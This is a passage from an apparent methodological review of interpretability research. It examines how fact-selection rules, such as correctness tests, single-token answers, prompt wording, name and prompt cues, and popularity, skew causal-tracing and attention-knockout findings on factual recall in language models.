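The comparison also depends on measuring gaps in percentage points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts not stored was 11 times as high among rare facts as among popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while the share of stored facts not recalled was only 2.4 times as high. Percentage points are better for explaining which facts drop out of a sample, because they reflect how many facts each kind of failure removes. But a small gap in percentage points does not mean that rarity has little influence on storage.

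The standard for recall was also stricter than the standard for storage, since a fact had to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall questions. If a model could name a fact's object but not its subject, or the reverse, the fact counted as stored but not recalled. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. The Wikipedia text may also have helped models guess some answers, although the selection process was meant to remove guessable facts.

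### Facts that depend on the wording of the prompt

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested how far recall depends on the wording of a prompt. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on made-up capitals in two stages. In the first, one copy saw capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other also saw them in four other forms, including questions and instructions. In the second, both copies learned the same 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

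On 300 of these new capitals, both copies completed the original sentence correctly more than 99% of the time. Neither copy had seen the form "- Capital of X:" in training. When prompted with it, the copy trained only on sentences got none right, while the other got 97.7%. If researchers had used this prompt to select facts for the sentence-only copy, they would have excluded every capital it had just learned.

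The last words of the prompt mattered most. In a version of the experiment with five relations, changing the end of the same prompt from a colon to "is" raised the first copy's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Jang and colleagues also raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3% without changing the prompt, by replacing the hidden state just before the answer with the one from the successful prompt. The model had therefore stored the excluded facts, and its failure to produce them arose in the part of its computation that a causal study might examine.

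Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between their two styles of wording in any of 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible because Calderon and colleagues used complete questions and models with much broader training. Varied wording in training helped even Pythia. The copy trained on five forms could handle several new ones, though it scored only 16.5% on prompts such as "X's capital is". Wording is therefore most likely to exclude facts when researchers test small models with unfinished sentences, as many causal studies do.

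### Answers that do not fit the format

The single-token rule tends to favour familiar words, because developers usually build a tokeniser's vocabulary from character sequences that are common in text. The rule can therefore select for popularity as well as brevity.

*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) examines whether systems that search for documents favour passages containing a likely answer. It uses only single-token answers that the model already preferred to an alternative. The paper acknowledges that the single-token restriction "excludes many valid multi-token answers" and describes its results as rates within the selected set, not rates for factual queries in general. It also reports the same bias with longer answers, but only anecdotally.

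Some researchers remove facts with several valid answers because a dataset may list only one of them. If the dataset lists Anna as a person's child and the model names Anna's brother, the test marks a true answer as wrong. Calderon and colleagues checked their questions with Google Search and discarded any with more than one answer. This removed 10.6% of the original questions that asked for an object, and later checks removed more.

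Researchers can use causal methods to study facts with several correct answers if they design the experiment around them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) used causal tracing on questions where the model lists several answers in turn. It found that both the subject and the answers already given were important to the next answer, and examined how the model avoids repeating itself. A study limited to facts with one answer would leave out how earlier answers affect later ones.

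Researchers remove facts that change, such as a company's chief executive or a country's population, because the correct answer depends on the date. A model may give an answer that was true when its training data were collected and fail a test based on newer data. Calderon and colleagues excluded time-sensitive facts, so their results cannot show whether models store or recall them differently from stable facts.

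Relations with very many possible answers are hard to turn into multiple-choice tests. In BEAR, the set of facts that Sindlinger and colleagues used, each question has between 5 and 60 possible answers. A question about a person's mother does not fit, because it could have thousands. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) samples 50 wrong options per relation. This keeps relations with more possible answers but makes them easier, because the model no longer has to rank the correct answer above every alternative.

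Relations with many possible answers are also harder to guess, so correctness tests and minimum group sizes tend to remove more of them.

### Language and region

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, provide direct evidence of how selection affects languages in a causal study. They applied causal tracing to three multilingual models and kept only the facts each model completed correctly. The counts for seven of their languages were:

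| Language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | 1,380 | 1,913 | 1,192 |
| Arabic | 811 | 1,790 | 488 |
| Korean | 116 | 308 | 630 |
| Hebrew | 13 | 107 | 565 |
| Japanese | 6 | 42 | 358 |
| Persian | 7 | 31 | 406 |

Fierro and colleagues dropped Hebrew, Japanese and Persian for XGLM and EuroLLM, and Korean for XGLM, because so few facts remained. Their finding that the tracing patterns were similar across languages therefore does not cover the languages dropped for each model.

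XGLM and EuroLLM were trained on Japanese, but not on Hebrew or Persian, so the low Japanese counts may have more to do with grammar. Both models generate text from left to right, so Fierro and colleagues used only templates that end with the object. Japanese sentences normally end with a verb, which probably left few suitable templates. For mT5, which can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, they used all the templates, and 358 Japanese facts passed for that model. The models also differ in other ways, so word order may explain only part of the difference.

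Badly written prompts can also make a model's knowledge look worse than it is. The mLAMA dataset covers 53 languages, but its creators checked the templates by hand in only three, according to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*. In languages such as Russian and Czech, names change endings depending on their role in a sentence, so inserting a name unchanged can make the prompt ungrammatical.

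No one appears to have published a count of how many facts from each region of the world remain after selection in a causal study, but accuracy tests give an idea of what to expect. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about national statistics, such as fertility rates, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. They asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

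In English, the models on average answered 20% of the questions about Nigeria correctly, and 49% to 50% of those about Britain and the United States. A correctness test would therefore keep about two and a half times as many British or American facts as Nigerian ones. Asking in Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries. The drop was smaller for Nigeria partly because the models already got most of those questions wrong in English.

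Afolabi and colleagues conclude that most of the Nigerian facts are missing from the models, since letting the models answer Nigerian-language questions in English barely improved their scores. That result makes it unlikely that the models knew the answers but could not express them in, say, Yorùbá. Unlike Calderon and colleagues, they did not test recall with the surrounding source text, so the models may still have stored facts that the questions failed to retrieve. The 100 questions are not fully independent, since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report.

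They also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries. It scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Statistics made up 80% of the questions but only about 52% of the correct answers. A study that kept only the questions it answered correctly would therefore have a much larger share of culture and politics questions than the original set, even though it still included every country.

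### A table of exclusions

Researchers can show what selection removes by comparing a dataset's composition before and after each rule. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *FactNet* for a dataset that links statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to supporting passages in Wikipedia. They compared all facts with some evidence to those with strong evidence, meaning a link to the right entity or a matching entry in a page's information box.

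| Topic | Share of facts with any evidence | Share of facts with strong evidence | Facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic features | 21.5% | 26.2% | 94% |
| Species and other biological entities | 5.9% | 6.4% | 84% |
| People | 28.4% | 26.1% | 71% |
| Events | 3.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Creative works | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from their figures, using an overall retention rate of 77%. It shows differences that are easy to miss in the other two. For example, the stricter rule removed 40% of creative works, but their share fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

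For subjects with a known location, Europe's share rose from 34.2% to 35.4% and sub-Saharan Africa's fell from 5.0% to 4.4%. Facts about subjects in sub-Saharan Africa were therefore about 15% less likely to pass the stricter rule than facts about subjects in Europe. Shen and colleagues filtered by evidence in Wikipedia, not by a model's answers, so these percentages do not predict the losses in a causal study, though the same comparison would work equally well there.

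For a causal study, the table would need a column for each selection rule and rows for relation, popularity, answer length and region. This illustration uses invented numbers and a minimum of 25 facts per relation:

| Group | Candidate pool | Single-token answer | Correct answer | Minimum group size | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,800 | 2,600 | 26% |
| Relation: capital cities | 200 | 150 | 120 | 120 | 60% |
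| Relation: chief executives | 300 | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Most-viewed fifth of subjects | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,040 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Least-viewed fifth of subjects | 2,000 | 1,200 | 240 | 200 | 10% |
| One-token answers | 7,000 | 7,000 | 2,800 | 2,600 | 37% |
| Longer answers | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Subjects in Europe | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 34% |
| Subjects in Africa | 500 | 300 | 60 | 40 | 8% |

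The intermediate columns show which rule caused each loss. In this example, 60% of the African facts have a single-token answer, compared with 75% of the European ones. The difference is larger at the next step, where the model gets 20% of the remaining African facts right and 47% of the European ones. The minimum group size then removes every fact about chief executives, including the 20 the model got right.

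The order of the rules affects these figures, because a fact with a long answer that the model also gets wrong counts as a loss only at whichever step comes first. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting how many facts in the whole pool fail each rule separately. If they study several models, they should report separate columns for each one from the correctness test onwards.

Facts with no obvious region and answers that cannot be graded need their own rows, because dropping them without saying so would add another selection rule. Calderon and colleagues found that excluding a fact whenever any of its six storage and recall questions was ungradable would remove 5% of facts for Gemini 3 Pro but 46% for Gemma 3 1B. They chose a looser rule that removed 1% and 10%, respectively.

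### Benchmarks that keep only failed questions

Some researchers instead keep the questions that models get wrong. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, did this for FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that models answer without searching the web. They wanted a test that would stay difficult for the best models.

The researchers started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then chose the least frequent topics among them. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to find a provisional answer to each question and kept the questions whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page. They then tested five open models without web access and discarded every question that any of them answered correctly. Human reviewers checked the remaining questions and corrected or removed faulty ones.

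A correctness test for any of those five models would have discarded the questions that FACTS Parametric keeps. The selection gap is therefore probably reversed, with most models scoring lower on the benchmark than they would on the original questions. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.5%. These scores measure how often each model correctly answered questions that five other models had failed to answer, not what share of users' factual questions it would answer correctly.

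As a hypothetical example, suppose the benchmark kept 2,000 of the 10,000 questions in the original pool. One model correctly answers 76% of the kept questions and 98% of the discarded ones, while another answers 31% and 95%. Their accuracy over the whole pool would be about 94% and 82%, so the gap between them would be 45 percentage points on the benchmark but only about 11 overall.

Researchers can still use the scores to compare models on the same difficult questions, although a low score can have several causes. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0%, but it did not attempt 67.6% of the questions, and it correctly answered about half of those it attempted. The benchmark also cannot separate facts a model never stored from facts it failed to recall.

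The choice of the five models affects which questions remain. Cheng and colleagues used open models so that the selection would not depend on the proprietary models they planned to evaluate. The selection is only partly independent of those models if models tend to miss the same facts, as Aijaz and colleagues found for obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. A model with gaps similar to those of the five would do worse on this benchmark than an equally knowledgeable model with different gaps.

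## Correct answers that do not come from recall

A correctness test excludes some facts that a model has stored. It also keeps some that the model may never have stored, because a model can reach the right answer without recalling it.

A model can answer correctly without recalling a fact, for example by guessing from a person's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT, a 2018 model that fills in masked words, on the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Selecting facts by whether BERT answers correctly would keep the first one, although the two wrong answers suggest that BERT was guessing from how the names look.

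Sometimes the subject contains the answer. A model can complete "Fiat Multipla is produced by" by repeating a word it has just read.

A model can also guess the answer from the rest of the prompt. Among the CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly, Saynova and colleagues found one ending in "professionally plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is the obvious next word whoever the athlete is.

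The model may also guess correctly. GPT-2 XL had Russia among its three most probable answers for one wording of a question about where the music label Sonar Kollektiv was founded, but not for any other wording, which suggests a guess. That guess was wrong, since the correct answer was Berlin. Over thousands of such questions, though, some guesses will be right, and selecting for correct answers will keep them in the sample.

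### Early evidence from BERT

Much of the early work on cues used LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts. To find out how much of BERT's score came from names, Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions in which a name hinted at the answer. They first removed questions whose answer appeared in the subject's name, which made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in, and removed the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three answers. This step removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

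Deleting the questions lowered the score of the smaller version of BERT, averaged over relations, from 29.2% to 20.2%. The deleted questions might have been easier for other reasons, but that probably does not explain most of the fall. When the researchers replaced each subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia, deleting the same questions lowered the score only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examined cues in the rest of the prompt. In LAMA, a relation's five most common answers cover 48% of its facts on average, so a model can score well by favouring common answers. The researchers built a second dataset with the same 41 relations but made every answer equally common within its relation, so the top five covered only 8%. BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52% of the questions in the new dataset, compared with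 58% in LAMA, while its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Part of that fall may be because the new dataset has more facts with uncommon answers, which could be harder to recall.

Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence by hiding the subject in the prompts. For more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without the subject correlated above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was present. Cao and colleagues also found that some prompts scored well because they happened to suggest the dataset's common answers. On questions about where people worked, the prompt "was born in" scored 40%, while "used to work in" scored 11%.

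A third kind of cue is an association with the subject, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how such associations influence 32 models of the same general type as BERT. They counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sentence in the training text. For the smaller BERT, they estimated that an object's chance of being predicted rose by 18.5 percentage points if it was the object that appeared most often with the subject rather than second most often. Many of the prompts asked about a different relation, so the object that appeared most often was often the wrong answer.

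The same method gave an effect of 12.4 points for the object that appeared most often with the prompt's wording, and 3.0 points for having seen the exact sentence. Elazar and colleagues worked from counts without retraining any model, so these estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the counts and the predictions. They note that an educated guess is reasonable when the training text doesn't contain the fact. However, their facts came from a database built on Wikipedia, which these models were trained on.

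### How PrISM sorts predictions

The BERT studies measured what models answered. Saynova and colleagues examined whether answers based on cues and guesses also look different inside a model. Their method, PrISM, uses three tests.

The first criterion is whether the model is completing a fact at all. The prompt must contain a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be the right type of answer, so "the" does not count as a birthplace.

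The second is confidence, measured by agreement across wordings (in the top three for at least five wordings, against only one for a guess).

The third test is whether the answer seems to come from memory or from a cue. The researchers flag a prediction for word overlap if it matches part of the subject. To detect name cues, they give the model prompts such as "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and flag the prediction if it is among the ten most probable continuations. To detect prompt cues, they replace the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and again check whether the prediction is in the top ten. They also treat a fact as likely to be memorised if its subject averaged more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views in 2019.

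These tests define four scenarios. The examples and counts below are for GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Subjects | Requirements | Example | Prompts (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | The sentence does not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real, 1,000 views or fewer | Predicted for one wording only | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 3,282 (3,181) |
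| Heuristics recall | Invented | Predicted for at least five wordings, with one kind of cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" | 8,352 (1,868) |
| Exact fact recall | Real, over 1,000 views | Predicted for at least five wordings, no cue found, correct | "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" → "Japan" | 1,322 (191) |

The real facts come from LAMA and cover seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of formation, and capital cities. For heuristics recall, the researchers took names from an online generator and checked that none matched a Wikidata entry, so that the model could not have memorised anything about them.

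GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B each have a separate dataset, because each model has its own knowledge and its own cues. The exact recall group contains 580 and 601 facts for the two Llama models, more than for GPT-2 XL.

Only the exact recall group requires the model's answer to be correct. Joseph Clay came from Philadelphia, not Ohio, and no answer about Balo Windhair's citizenship could be correct. The guesswork and heuristics groups show how a model behaves when it guesses or uses a cue, but because they include such answers, they are not samples of the correct answers that a correctness test wrongly keeps.

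### An audit of the GPT-2 XL prompts

Saynova and colleagues also applied their filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly, the pool behind the original causal tracing results. They found possible cues in 510 and low-popularity subjects in about 365. These two groups overlap, as the full breakdown shows:

| | Possible cue | No cue found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
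| 1,000 page views or fewer | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| More than 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| No popularity score | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

At least one warning sign applies to 703 prompts (58%). The 478 prompts with a popular subject and no detected cue (40%) are the most likely to involve exact recall. Some of these may still be lucky guesses, which the confidence test can't rule out because it needs several wordings of each fact and CounterFact has only one in this pool. However, GPT-2 XL may well have recalled many of the 338 facts that have both a popular subject and a possible cue. For example, a model can recall that Jean Marais spoke French even though his name also suggests it.

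Of the 510 flagged prompts, 335 had only a prompt cue, 155 only a name cue, and 20 both. Some evidence supports the prompt flags. Damaging the subject lowered the answer's probability less when a prompt had a prompt flag, with a correlation of −0.41 between the flag and the share of probability lost. Of the 22 prompts for which damage raised the probability, 18 had a prompt flag. Several ended in "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam".

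The name flags are less informative. The researchers could run this test on only 205 prompts, and by their counts it flagged 175 of them, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%). People's names often match their nationality or language, so checking whether the correct answer is among ten candidates will flag most correct answers, whether or not the model used the name.

Cues were also only slightly more common among low-popularity subjects (47%) than among popular ones (41%). If GPT-2 XL had mainly relied on cues when it lacked the fact, we would expect a larger difference among its correct answers. The filters probably flag many cues that the model did not need and miss others that it did need.

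The selection procedure introduced some cues, because the words that GPT-2 XL generated before the answer stayed in the prompt. As a result, "ice" could appear before "hockey", and eight prompts contained "not".

### Causal tracing by scenario

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario and averaged the normalised indirect effects. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced the clear peak that the original study reported in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

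For generic language modelling, the MLPs at the last subject token were not decisive, and the important states were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. Guesswork showed a similar late peak, while the peak for exact recall was much smaller. Heuristics recall had no single decisive position, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. Among heuristics recall predictions, those based on prompt cues depended more on the last token of the prompt than those based on name cues. This makes sense, since a model that follows the prompt's wording relies less on the subject. The results for the two Llama models led to the same main conclusions.

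The researchers then combined 330 exact recall prompts with 340 from heuristics recall and 330 from guesswork. The average again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though the heuristics recall and guesswork prompts, 67% of the total, do not show this peak on their own.

An average can peak where only one group of facts has a strong effect, if the effects of the others are weak and spread over many places. Suppose that repairing a middle layer recovers 60% of the lost probability for recalled facts and 10% for all others. If a third of the facts in the sample are recalled, the average is about 27%, which may still be the highest point on the map. The position of a peak is therefore weak evidence of how many facts share it.

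Saynova and colleagues show that the published pattern would look much the same if most of the sample had not involved exact recall. They acknowledge that this does not establish that the original sample was such a mixture. They chose the proportions themselves, and the audit can't show how many of the 1,209 answers came from cues.

The peak is sharper when the researchers remove likely guesses and cues, and it disappears for text that requires no stored fact. These results strengthen the original hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs help a model recall a fact about a subject. But they also narrow it to exact recall, which a correctness test alone does not isolate.

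The scenarios differ enough that a small neural network, given the tracing results for a single prompt, identified the correct scenario 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In GPT-2 XL, it classified 180 of 250 exact recall prompts correctly and 52 as heuristics recall. These accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because the exact recall group contains about seven prompts per fact. Unless the researchers kept all wordings of a fact together when they divided the data, they tested the network partly on facts that were also in its training data.

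### What happens when attention is blocked

Saynova and colleagues also repeated experiments from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that recall has three steps. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention then extracts the answer from that hidden state. The evidence came only from prompts that the models answered correctly, including the same 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL.

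In attention knockout, the main method, researchers stop the last token from receiving information from chosen earlier tokens over a range of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL) and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the subject in middle to upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%, while blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

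The results for GPT-2 XL depend heavily on the scenario:

| Prompts | Largest fall when the subject is blocked | Largest fall when the other words are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Geva and colleagues | 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact fact recall | 80% | about 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | close to none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

(For the 15%, the paper prints "15% to 45%", which appears to compare its own result with the earlier one.)

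The exact recall results support the first claim, that critical information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. The effect is stronger than in the original study, and attention layers extract the answer more often. At least for exact recall, the results do not support the second claim, that early information from the other words in the prompt is critical. Those words matter much more for guesswork and generic text.

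Saynova and colleagues conclude that the 2023 figures seem to average over recall and guesswork. The numbers roughly fit this conclusion, since an equal mix of recall and guesswork would give falls of about 60% and 33%. However, the largest falls may occur at different layers, so they may not average exactly.

PrISM's selection rules could also explain why the other words have a weak effect. To count as exact recall, a prediction must persist across at least five rewordings of the prompt, and the prompt must not suggest it without the subject. Both rules favour answers that depend on the subject rather than the other words, so some of the contrast with the 2023 result may come from how PrISM selects facts. The prompts also differ. PrISM uses short templates that begin with the subject, such as "[X] was born in", while CounterFact prompts can be longer and more varied.

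Averaging also hides a difference within heuristics recall. Blocking the subject raised the answer's probability for prompt cues and slightly lowered it for name cues, so the subject appears to hardly matter when the two groups are combined, even though it matters in both.

### PrISM's own selection rules

PrISM uses several selection rules instead of one. The researchers used only relations with multiple templates that begin with the subject and end with the object. They excluded relations in which subjects and objects often overlap or a few answers dominate, because these have the most obvious cues. After they also applied the page-view cut-off, the agreement rule and the cue filters, GPT-2 XL had 191 exact recall facts. The 1,000 prompts in the exact recall analysis for GPT-2 XL are therefore rewordings of at most 191 facts, and a confidence interval that treats the prompts as independent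 would be too narrow.

The scenarios differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. Exact recall uses popular subjects, guesswork uses obscure ones, and heuristics recall uses made-up names. Differences in the tracing results could come partly from how familiar the name is. They could also come partly from how probable the answer is, since the pattern changed when the researchers switched to low-probability predictions. Tracing the 478 unflagged and 338 flagged popular facts from CounterFact separately would be a fairer comparison, because both groups contain real, fairly well-known subjects and correct answers.

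The filters miss some cues, and they cannot show whether the model used the ones they detect. When GPT-2 XL completed prompts about invented subjects, 1,771 of its confident predictions triggered none of the filters. These were about 17% of the confident predictions with at most one kind of cue. The model cannot have recalled facts about invented subjects, so these predictions must have had another source. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

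The exact recall group could contain similar cases. One of its examples is the completion "Singapore" for "Thomas Ong is a citizen of". The filters found no cue, although Ong is a common surname in Singapore. The page-view rule reduces this problem, because a model is more likely to have stored facts about a popular subject, but the rule does not show that the model used those facts.

None of PrISM's filters checks for associations with the subject, such as Obama with Chicago, though popular subjects may have many. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that come from such associations. They collected 12,293 answers from each of two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They classified a wrong answer as associated if blocking attention to the subject changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers.

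LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. The associated errors had nearly the same internal pattern as the correct answers. Some of that similarity follows from the definition of associated errors, which uses attention to the subject. But the patterns also matched when the researchers disrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and the definition does not use those disruptions. Associated errors made up 14% of answers in the most popular group of subjects and 1% in the least popular.

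When an answer depends strongly on the subject's hidden state, the model may be retrieving something it associates with the subject, whether or not that is the fact in question. If Obama's association with Chicago can produce a wrong answer about where he was born, it can also produce a right answer about where he taught. PrISM's exact recall group could include such answers.

Cheang and colleagues treat every correct answer as a recalled fact. But their threshold is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. If judged by the standard they apply to errors, those answers would count as not driven by an association with the subject.

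### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated PrISM's comparison of scenarios on models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have traced newer models, but they still select facts mainly by whether the model ranks the right answer above the alternatives.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the model had completed correctly. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar effect in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect. Follow-up tests did not fully agree on the role of those attention layers. Damaging them again after causal tracing's repair step hardly reduced the effect, but setting their outputs to zero suggested that they contribute to recall.

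Park and Jo found a smaller difference between model families in 2026. In all four of their models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the main early site was in the MLPs at the last subject token, and Qwen and Dream had a secondary contribution from early attention. Both studies looked at correct answers without separating recall from cues, so a difference between model families could reflect how often each one uses cues as well as how it recalls facts. Park and Jo began with the 1,209 prompts from the audit, 42% of which contained a possible cue for GPT-2 XL. The share for newer models could be higher or lower, because the filters depend on each model's predictions.

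*PRISM Edit* (2026), which is unrelated to PrISM, follows the same practice. It traced 500 facts tied to particular dates, all of which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly.

Requiring a large total effect can exclude answers that come from prompt cues, because those cues remain when the subject is damaged. It does not exclude answers that come from name cues or word overlap, because those are part of the subject and disappear with it. Lu and colleagues include this requirement in their selection rules. They illustrate their method with the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the correct answer is Virginia and the foil is Milan. A model could prefer Virginia by copying the first word, and noise on the subject would weaken that preference, so the fact could pass both of their thresholds without any recall.

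There is little reason to expect larger models to stop using cues. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on invented biographies in which surnames predicted details such as birth city. As they strengthened this link, methods that detect wrong answers from confidence or hidden states became much less reliable. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

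Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions and sampled ten answers to each. The answers agreed more often when the things named in the question and the answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. Part of this increase may reflect real knowledge, since frequently mentioned facts are also easier to learn. But the researchers report that strong associations made models more consistent even when their answers were wrong.

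Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence of recall. This experiment repeated one wording, which is an easier test than varying it, but PrISM's invented subjects show that cues can lead a model to the same prediction even when the wording changes. GPT-2 XL had "Canada" among its top three predictions for the citizenship of one invented subject, Balo Windhair, in five wordings.

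## Repeating the analysis on other samples

Researchers can often find out whether a selection rule has changed a result by running the same analysis on other facts. They should start with the excluded facts, because measuring those gives the selection gap directly. They can then vary the selection rules, reword the prompts, and compare small samples with larger ones.

### Measuring the excluded facts

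Researchers often exclude facts they could have measured. For example, they can run causal tracing on any fact with a single-token answer, even if the model gets it wrong.

A random sample of the excluded facts is usually enough to estimate the selection gap. Suppose a model correctly answers 2,800 of 7,000 facts, and repairing one layer raises the correct answer's probability by an average of 9 percentage points on those 2,800. The researchers trace a random 300 of the other 4,200 and find an average of 2 points. The average over all 7,000 facts is then (2,800 × 9 + 4,200 × 2) / 7,000 = 4.8 points, so the selection gap is 9 − 4.8 = 4.2 points. If effects on the excluded facts have a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 300 gives the gap to within about 0.7 points.

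In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three interpretability tools help an AI agent predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. For the main dataset, they used a language model to remove cases with no coherent cause, cases where the edit changed several things at once, and cases that did not seem reproducible. None of the tools helped on the filtered data, and Karvonen and colleagues report that the unfiltered data led to qualitatively the same conclusions.

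### Tracing the correct answer or the model's own answer

If a fact passes a top-token test, the correct answer is also the model's own answer. On facts the model gets wrong, these answers differ, so researchers have to choose which one to trace.

Measuring the model's own answer instead of the correct one can change the result substantially. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at a probability of 50% and "Canberra" at 20%. Damaging the subject lowers these to 5% and 2%, and repairing one layer raises them to 35% and 3%. The layer's indirect effect is 30 percentage points for the model's own answer and 1 for the correct one. Both measurements are right, because the repaired state links Australia to Sydney but does little to restore Canberra.

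Tracing the correct answer still measures how much a state contributes to recalling the true fact, and it lets researchers average retained and excluded facts on the same measure. But when the correct answer starts with a low probability, raw effects are small and normalised ones are unstable, so a small average doesn't show that a layer plays no part in recalling these facts. Measuring the correct answer's lead over a foil in logits, as Lu and colleagues did, can reveal effects too small to see in probabilities.

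Researchers who trace the model's own answer are studying how it produces that answer, whether true or false. The effects are larger and easier to measure. *Focus on Your Question!* (2024) used this approach to compare correct and failed answers in commonsense reasoning. Saynova and colleagues also traced the predicted token, which was their only option for invented subjects. But an average over a model's own answers describes how it answers questions in general, not just how it recalls facts.

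Reading the model's answers can also reveal marking errors. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched for the training passages behind 1,592 answers that a model had apparently got wrong. For 28.5% of them, it found a passage supporting the model's answer, and many of these answers were valid alternatives. For example, the dataset listed Ricky Gervais's occupation as comedian, but the model answered "actor". Researchers should therefore check some of the answers marked wrong by hand before treating them as failures of recall.

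### Right and wrong answers in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, measured an intervention on both right and wrong answers. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Its task was to compare numbers rather than recall facts, answering "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise. The hypothesis was that Alpaca works out two intermediate results: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

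To test this, the researchers swapped parts of hidden states between prompts. Suppose one prompt gives a price of $5 and limits of $2 and $8, so the answer is "yes". Another gives a price of $1 and limits of $3 and $7, so the price is below the lower limit. The researchers take the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the lower-limit result in the second prompt and copy it into the first. If the hypothesis is right, Alpaca should now answer "no" to the first prompt. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the answer the hypothesis predicts:

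interchange accuracy = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

Alpaca answered 85% of the ordinary examples correctly. Wu and colleagues then built a set of 1,000 examples that it got wrong, and repeated the analysis on that set and on correct answers only. For each set, they report the highest interchange accuracy at any layer and token position, and the correlation between its full pattern of scores and that of the main experiment.

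| Examples | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest interchange accuracy | Correlation with main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
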